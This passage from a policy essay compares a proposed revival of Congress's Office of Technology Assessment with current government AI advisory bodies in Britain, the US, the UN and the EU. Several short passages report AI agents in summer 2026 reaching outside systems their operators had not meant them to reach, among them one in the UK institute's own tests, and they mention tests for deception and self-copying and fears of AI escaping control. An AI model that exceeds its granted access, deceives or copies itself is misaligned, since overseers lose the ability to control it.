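The bill specifies no funding, so passing it alone would improve the law but not reopen the office. According to Will, supporters most recently requested $6 million, which is less than a fifth of OTA's last full-year budget after adjusting for inflation.

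The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, has published a different design. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would set up the adviser's office that NAPA's panel recommended. Any member or committee could ask the office for an assessment. The office would also hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders, help committees recruit specialists, and keep a database of science fellows and openings.

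The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser for a five-year term from six candidates, three from CRS and three from GAO's science team. The deputy would have to come from the other agency. This would give both agencies a stake in the office and make quarrels over duplication less likely.

The draft protects the office less well from party politics. The Speaker and the president pro tempore normally belong to their chambers' majority parties, so a party that controlled both chambers could choose the adviser alone. Either chamber could also remove the adviser on its own by simple resolution. By Bimber's reasoning, an adviser who depends on the majority has more reason to please it than OTA's staff did. A cross-reference error in the draft would also require congressional leaders to carry out the removal clause, rather than the appointment clause,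 within 90 days.

H.R. 10946 has very little time left, because it will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress under a new number and start over in committee. They presumably knew this when they introduced it two months before the end, and may have wanted a text and a Republican cosponsor ready for the next Congress.

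### The argument over revival

Opponents of reviving OTA can now make a better case that it would duplicate GAO's work than Packard could in 1995. He expected GAO to take over work it had never done, but GAO now has a team, a method and a longer list of assessments than many parliamentary offices could produce. In 2007 the Senate Appropriations Committee decided against a separate office because money was short, and judged that GAO's nonpartisan, fact-based reporting met the need. A small new office would also have to hire from the same pool of experts as GAO, and Congress might pay for it out of GAO's budget.

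A second objection follows from the view that Congress mainly has trouble absorbing information. NAPA's panel and the Belfer Center both held this view, though neither opposed a new body for science and technology. Committee staffs are much smaller than in 1981, so $6 million might do more good if it paid for a few dozen technical specialists on those committees, who would be there every day and know which questions were urgent.

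In 2018 the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors reviving OTA, collected the usual conservative objections. Some Republicans saw OTA as ideologically biased, and some feared that its reports would supply arguments for more regulation or that Congress would be adding another bureaucracy of experts. Reopening the office would also embarrass the party that closed it. R Street still thought that restarting OTA was the easiest way for Congress to improve its knowledge of technology. Obernolte, who supports a revival, makes an argument that might win over other Republicans. He says that good advice would let Congress address hard problems "without unnecessarily hindering innovation".

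Supporters of revival reply that GAO and CRS were built for other purposes. The Federation of American Scientists argues that GAO mainly evaluates existing programs, while CRS must answer questions on every subject before Congress. In their 2025 funding letter, members of Congress acknowledged that both agencies had improved but saw "significant persisting gaps" (Center for Study of Responsive Law, 2025). The two agencies' purposes do differ from OTA's, but GAO's recent papers on neural implants and general-purpose robots are forward-looking in much the way the Federation wants.

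Supporters also point to lobbying. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which comes to more than 350 people. Congress is unlikely to fund an office that large. A smaller office could help members check what lobbyists tell them, but so could GAO, if members knew to ask.

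Supporters' claims about savings are harder to accept. The 2025 letter credits OTA's studies with ending the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which subsidized substitutes for oil, and saving tens of billions of dollars. But oil prices had been falling for years when Congress closed the corporation in the mid-1980s, which alone gave members a strong reason to end the subsidies. OTA's work may have helped them make the case for closing it.

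The best argument for a separate office is that members of both parties would sit on its board and share responsibility for what it studied. The sponsors hope that this would make them trust and use the results. GAO's technology team has no such board. Its reports may be just as fair, but fewer members have a personal reason to read them or to defend the team when the budget is short. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that trust would not be enough. It blames OTA's closure on lack of demand and wants a new office to build demand from the start.

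Congress could test part of this argument without creating a new office. GAO keeps records of who asks for its help, so Congress could count how many members outside the committee leadership have used GAO's technology team and see whether the gap that supporters describe still exists.

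## What this means for advice on AI risk

Governments already get advice on AI without a revived OTA. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have set up teams that test advanced AI models, and groups of governments have asked panels of scientists to summarize the evidence. Most of this advice concerns harm that powerful models might do, such as by helping someone break into a hospital's computers or design a biological weapon, or by acting in ways their makers did not intend and do not know how to stop.

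The table lists the five main bodies as they stood in December 2026.

| Body | Whom it serves | Legal footing | Money | Leadership | Changes of name or home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | UK ministers | Government decision | About $80 million a year | Henry de Zoete, director | AI Safety Institute until February 2025; moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 |
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | Government decision; a bill would put it into law | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Acting director since July 2026 | Three names since 2023 |
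| International AI Safety Report | The governments that back it | Agreement at a 2023 summit | UK institute has supplied the secretariat | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Longer title for its 2024 interim edition |
| UN scientific panel | UN member states | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Support from the UN secretariat | Two co-chairs, elected by the members | None |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission and national regulators | EU AI Act, 2024 | Commission supplies the secretariat | Commission selects the experts | None |

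The UK budget figure is an estimate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's $10 million a year at about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

### The UK institute moves to the center of government

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year it hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), it was the first state organization to focus on the safety of advanced AI, and its main job is to test new models before and after their release. Labour's science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement that month (*AI Security Institute*, UK Parliament, 2025), he stressed national security and argued that Britain would get AI's economic benefits only if it reduced the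 risks.

The AI Security Institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the department within days. His government argued in *Machinery of Government changes* that technology and innovation were not separate sectors, and that each function should go where it would do most for the economy. Science went to the business department, while online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government on the prime minister's behalf, took over the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. A new AI Taskforce will work in an office that serves the prime minister and cabinet directly.

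In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. Reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and the department had only just recovered from being set up. The AI minister now works across two departments, but the government's own AI developers work in the Digital Service, which is in neither. Dunlop also doubted that moving AI to the center would speed up its use in public services, because the Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

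Her case is strong for the department as a whole but weaker for the institute, whose testers need access to AI companies more than they need the Digital Service. The government also announced the institute's destination at once. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported in August that ministers had not confirmed where most other teams would go, and *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (Times Higher Education, 2026) found that the business department would not confirm who the new science minister was. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, saw merit in spreading science and technology across government but feared that important issues would be missed.

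Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the old department, stayed responsible for AI and now attends cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) welcomed the continuity and the greater prominence. The institute therefore survived the department's break-up with a more senior minister, but it also depends more on one prime minister's interest in AI. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) lost its place in the White House when a president no longer wanted its advice.

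### The US center loses directors and stops publishing

CAISI has had a harder time. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although some experts think the term describes a hope more than a fact. People judge the center's advice largely by its record, and each new name makes that record harder to follow.

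The center has also changed directors repeatedly. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired that person within days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November.

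That gap matters more than the vacancies in the US CTO post, because the CTO had no defined duties. CAISI tests models for the government, and it needs someone who can negotiate with AI companies for access and defend unwelcome results.

Its budget is just under half of what OTA received in its last full year, before adjusting for inflation. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also sponsors H.R. 10946, that would write the center into law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte thought this too little and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. If the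 bill passes, the center will still need a yearly appropriation, as OTA did. Like H.R. 10946, the bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

Meanwhile the center has moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the technology news site The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. The administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a similar account.

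Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. PSAC's history has precedents for both. It was most useful when President Eisenhower could consult it directly, but President Johnson's government later cited its members in support of a decision they had opposed.

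By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. The timing suggests White House influence, since Lutnick had brought in Kratsios and Cairncross that spring, but the center also lost staff and two directors in those months, which alone could have interrupted publication. The center has continued to issue guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do something unauthorized, but guidance of this kind does not show the public which models failed a test.

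### Panels that belong to many governments

The other three bodies do not test models. They collect and weigh what other people have found.

The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Governments and international organizations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. No treaty or statute obliges anyone to continue it, and the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second.

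The UN panel has a firmer basis. In August 2025 the General Assembly resolved to create a group of 40 experts who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Under the resolution, the panel is to produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July and covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks.

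The EU's panel has the most power because it is written into the AI Act, which the European Commission enforces. The Commission selects the panel's independent experts, who help its AI Office supervise the most capable general-purpose models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. Neither the British institute nor CAISI has a comparable legal channel.

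### Who may ask, and who can end it

| Body | Who may ask | Speed | Who can end it | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Ministers | Dozens of tests in a few months | Ministers | Selected findings, and its review of its own incident |
| CAISI | Commerce Department and White House | Tests some models before release | The administration, or Congress through the budget | Guidance; it has stopped publishing model tests |
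| International AI Safety Report | Governments set its scope | Yearly, with updates | Governments, by withdrawing support | All its reports |
| UN panel | General Assembly | Yearly | General Assembly | Its reports |
| EU panel | AI Office and national regulators; it can also send alerts unasked | Alerts at any time | EU lawmakers, by amending the act | What company secrecy allows |

None of the five works for a legislature in the way that OTA did. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee, which was finishing an inquiry into AI and the future of work, asked the AI Security Institute for a meeting. On September 7 the committee's Labour chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director that a reply had taken almost two months and that the proposed date fell when MPs would be away at party conferences (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute may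 have been busy, since it was investigating an incident of its own and changing departments. But ministers would not have waited two months for a meeting, and an MP who wants AI explained is better served by POST or the House of Commons Library.

American legislators have the same difficulty. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Jay Clayton, the president's AI adviser, to ask for a stronger approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. White House officials don't have to answer senators the way OTA had to answer committees.

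Most of these bodies would also be easy to end. British ministers could close the AI Security Institute without asking Parliament to repeal anything, and the Commerce secretary could probably fold CAISI into the rest of NIST. To end the EU's panel, the European Parliament and the member governments would both have to agree to amend the AI Act. This gives it the strongest legal protection, although the Commission could still neglect it, much as presidents have left seats on their own councils unfilled.

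The AI Security Institute has one advantage that OTA lacked, a routine role in another organization's work. Narayan has said that the institute will supply evidence as the government decides whether its cybersecurity rules should cover AI systems that act on their own. The National Cyber Security Centre, which gives British organizations security advice, would notice if this evidence stopped. The Congressional Budget Office had similar protection in 1995.

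### Twelvefold in eighteen months

OTA's reports often took two years. How much such a delay would matter for AI depends on how fast the subject changes. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament of September 7, reported the institute's measurement that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models had improved substantially faster.

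If the length of the tasks that AI models can handle doubles every five months, it grows about twelvefold during an 18-month study (18 ÷ 5 = 3.6 doublings, and 2 to the power of 3.6 is about 12). In the two weeks that H.R. 10946 allows for answering questions, it grows by about 7 percent.

The growth factor depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. The institute had earlier found a doubling time of about eight months for some cyber tasks, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The table gives the growth factor for both doubling times.

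| Time taken | Example | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Answer under H.R. 10946 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 13 weeks | Writing a POSTnote | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 months | Longest likely wait for a POSTnote | 3 | 2 |
| 18 months | A fairly quick OTA report | 12 | 5 |
| 26 months | Average OTA report in the 1993 review | 37 | 10 |

If the length of tasks that AI models can finish grows twelvefold during an 18-month study, a correct finding can be wrong by the time it is published. Suppose a committee asks whether AI models can break into a power company's network without human help. The assessors find that this would take a skilled person eight hours, and that the best models reliably finish only tasks that take such a person one hour. They correctly write that models cannot yet do it. At that rate, going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or 15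 months. The committee receives the report in month 18 and is reassured, although models have been able to break in for three months. A study of drone spraying would not have this problem, because the distance wind carries droplets does not change during the study.

The calculation is only a rough guide because it extends a trend from less than two years of data, for one kind of task in a test setting. Success in a test also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Narayan thought that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents reached outside systems that their operators had not meant them to reach. Even with the slower doubling time, though, a report that took 18 months would describe models about a fifth as capable, by this measure, as those in use when it came out.

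Assessors can report the trend as well as the latest result. The committee in the example would then read that, if the trend held, models should be able to break in after about 15 months. Assessors can also state findings as conditions, for example that the power company needs a new defense once models can finish eight-hour tasks. A standing team can also keep testing. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months, including tests for deception and for models copying themselves. OTA usually assembled a new team for each study and lost much of the knowledge when the team left.

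Fast testing helps less if the results reach lawmakers late. In May the institute published its estimate that the length of tasks models could handle was doubling every five months. Narayan put the estimate before Parliament in September. At that rate, the tasks would have become roughly 70 percent longer by then.

Long studies still suit questions that change slowly, such as who should pay when an AI system harms someone. The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025 and reported in September 2026. In those 14 months, on the five-month trend, the length of task that AI can complete would have grown about sevenfold, and the committee conceded that no report could keep pace with the technology. But the argument for its main proposals does not depend on task length. It called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator because many existing regulators each cover some AI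 harms and nobody coordinates them.

### Evidence that the companies hold

The scientists who opposed the supersonic airliner and the antiballistic missile had been inside the government, but the physics they relied on was public. Ashton Carter could write about missile defense without classified details for the same reason. Advisers on AI can test a publicly available model, but they cannot see an unreleased model, its training, or how fast a company's research is moving unless the company shows them.

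A company may let an independent evaluator use its internal data without letting the public see the evidence. For example, it might let the evaluator publish an estimate of how fast its models are improving but black out most of the supporting evidence, because the details could help other developers make faster progress.

Even if the company's reason is a good one, readers can learn the conclusion but cannot check how the evaluator reached it, so they must decide whether to trust the evaluator. Parliamentarians already judge research mainly by its source, but on most subjects another scientist can redo the work.

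British ministers present the AI Security Institute's early access to AI models as one of its strengths. In a June 2026 Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organizations to receive the Mythos and Fable models before Anthropic, an AI company, released them. Yet Britain has no law on the most advanced AI models, although Labour promised one in 2024. Rough notes that Parliament has given ministers a power to make AI safety regulations, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but that they have not used it. Companies therefore mostly decide what the institute sees.

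This complicates Bimber's account of how advisers relate to the politicians they serve. OTA had to keep the support of the politicians who funded it, while the AI Security Institute must also keep the cooperation of the companies that supply its evidence. A tester who publishes a result that damages a company may find it harder to get access to that company's next model.

Companies have reasons to cooperate anyway. Early testing can catch a flaw before it embarrasses them, and a government that loses voluntary access may make it compulsory. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, possibly because it thinks testing is useful, or because it prefers a federal tester that cannot block a release. But voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide, which is also when access matters most.

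The OTA board, by contrast, could subpoena documents, and federal agencies had to answer the office's requests. The EU has gone some way toward this by letting its panel ask the Commission to demand information from the maker of a general-purpose model when the panel needs it for its work. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, so the public would still depend on their judgment, but the company would no longer decide what they saw. Onwurah has asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments are still enough for Britain, and what companies must report when an AI system escapes its limits.

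One of the summer's incidents occurred in the institute's own tests, where it had deliberately given AI agents access to the internet. According to Narayan, the institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results, and it is now restricting internet access and monitoring tests as they run. Narayan, as the responsible minister, had an interest in presenting the episode well, but the institute set a good example by publishing its own failure, which gives people some reason to believe its reports on others.

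### Advisers who go to work for the companies

Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic appointed him to a global role that Onwurah called lobbying, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. On September 4 she wrote to Narayan that this created "a clear conflict of interest". In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what assessment the government had made before allowing this, and what would stop Clifford from passing on commercially valuable information, even by accident. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him leave the room for certain decisions.

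An adviser who has a stake in one matter, such as shares in a company that wants a grant, can step out of that decision. But when the adviser's employer works across the whole field, nearly every AI project that ARIA considers might help or hurt that employer. Clifford would have to step out so often that he could hardly chair the agency, or else take part in decisions in which Anthropic had at least an indirect interest.

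Advisers had conflicts of interest before AI. OTA put drug company officials on a panel about drug costs, but everyone knew whom they represented. With AI, part of the problem is that people move between government and the companies. An official who may soon apply for a job at an AI company has a reason to go easy on it, and neither a panel's membership list nor a public register would show this.

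One reason to tolerate such moves is that much of the expertise is in the companies. Someone who has trained a large model knows what can go wrong in ways an outsider may not, and a government that refused everyone with industry ties would get more independent but less informed advice. Public bodies also pay less than AI companies, so an adviser who had to give up all later work in the field might never take the post. These are good arguments for hiring people from industry, but weaker ones for letting someone hold a public chair and a company job at the same time. The agency could have found someone who knew as much about AI as Clifford and had no current employer in the field.

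The EU's panel has stricter rules. Its members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems, and each must publish a declaration of interests. These rules reduce conflicts of interest but may exclude some of the people who know the newest models best. The United States has taken the opposite approach. Trump has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, co-chaired by the technology investor David Sacks, for a report on AI's risks. Readers will have to judge that report partly by how openly the council deals with its members' investments.

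### When a list of options is too mild

Rough tells MPs that specialists disagree about AI's main risks, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Some think a superintelligent system could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, while others doubt that such a system is possible. OTA's neutral strategy of laying out options without taking sides suits disagreements over costs and benefits, but it may serve people badly when a minority of experts expects something irreversible.

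Suppose ten specialists advise on whether a company may release a model. Eight put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe at one in a thousand, and two put it at one in ten. A cautious report says that experts disagree and lists four options, from doing nothing to forbidding the release. All of this is true, but a minister who would never board an aircraft with a 2 percent chance of crashing might not realize from the report that the average of the ten estimates is also about 2 percent.

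The average also has a weakness, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the estimates against. If the two pessimists are wrong, the true figure is twenty times lower. A better report would give the range, explain why the two groups differ, and describe what evidence would change their minds. A single agreed view, like the one in SAGE's minutes, would have hidden the disagreement and the reasons for it.

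Such a report can still be neutral, as OTA's polygraph study was, but listing the options honestly is difficult. An adviser on AI who assumes that no government will halt a company's work could leave that option out, much as Britain's modelers were slow to study a lockdown in March 2020. A minister would then never see the drawbacks of a halt or what it would prevent.

Strong warnings also have drawbacks. If a panel predicts disaster every year and none comes, politicians will stop reading its reports, as some stopped trusting the British modelers whose worst-case scenarios did not come true. Even a correct warning may look partisan, because it helps people who already want to restrict the technology. And a clear warning can still be overlooked, as Richard Southwood's warning about mad cow disease was.

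Advisers can avoid some of this by answering narrower questions. The Federation of American Scientists describes a draft bill that AI lobbyists have circulated in Congress. One version would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Politicians should decide whether that threshold is too high, but an office could work out which of the summer's incidents would have met it and how early anyone could have known, without endorsing or opposing the bill.

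People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still support some of the same measures. When a journalist asked Narayan about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, he said the risks had grown and countries must build up their defenses (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). The government has committed £115 million to two programs, one on AI and biological threats and one to respond when AI agents go wrong. Someone who expects only ordinary accidents could support both, and someone who expects a loss of human control would probably support them too but think them far too small. A report that listed only measures everyone accepts would leave out that second person's warning.

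The EU's qualified alert separates the warning from the choice of policy. The panel tells the AI Office that a particular model poses a concrete risk and gives its reasons, and the Commission decides what to do. This would have suited Southwood, who had no formal way to make ministers respond to his warning. The panel's experts must still agree before they send an alert, and justifying one may require evidence that only the model's maker has.
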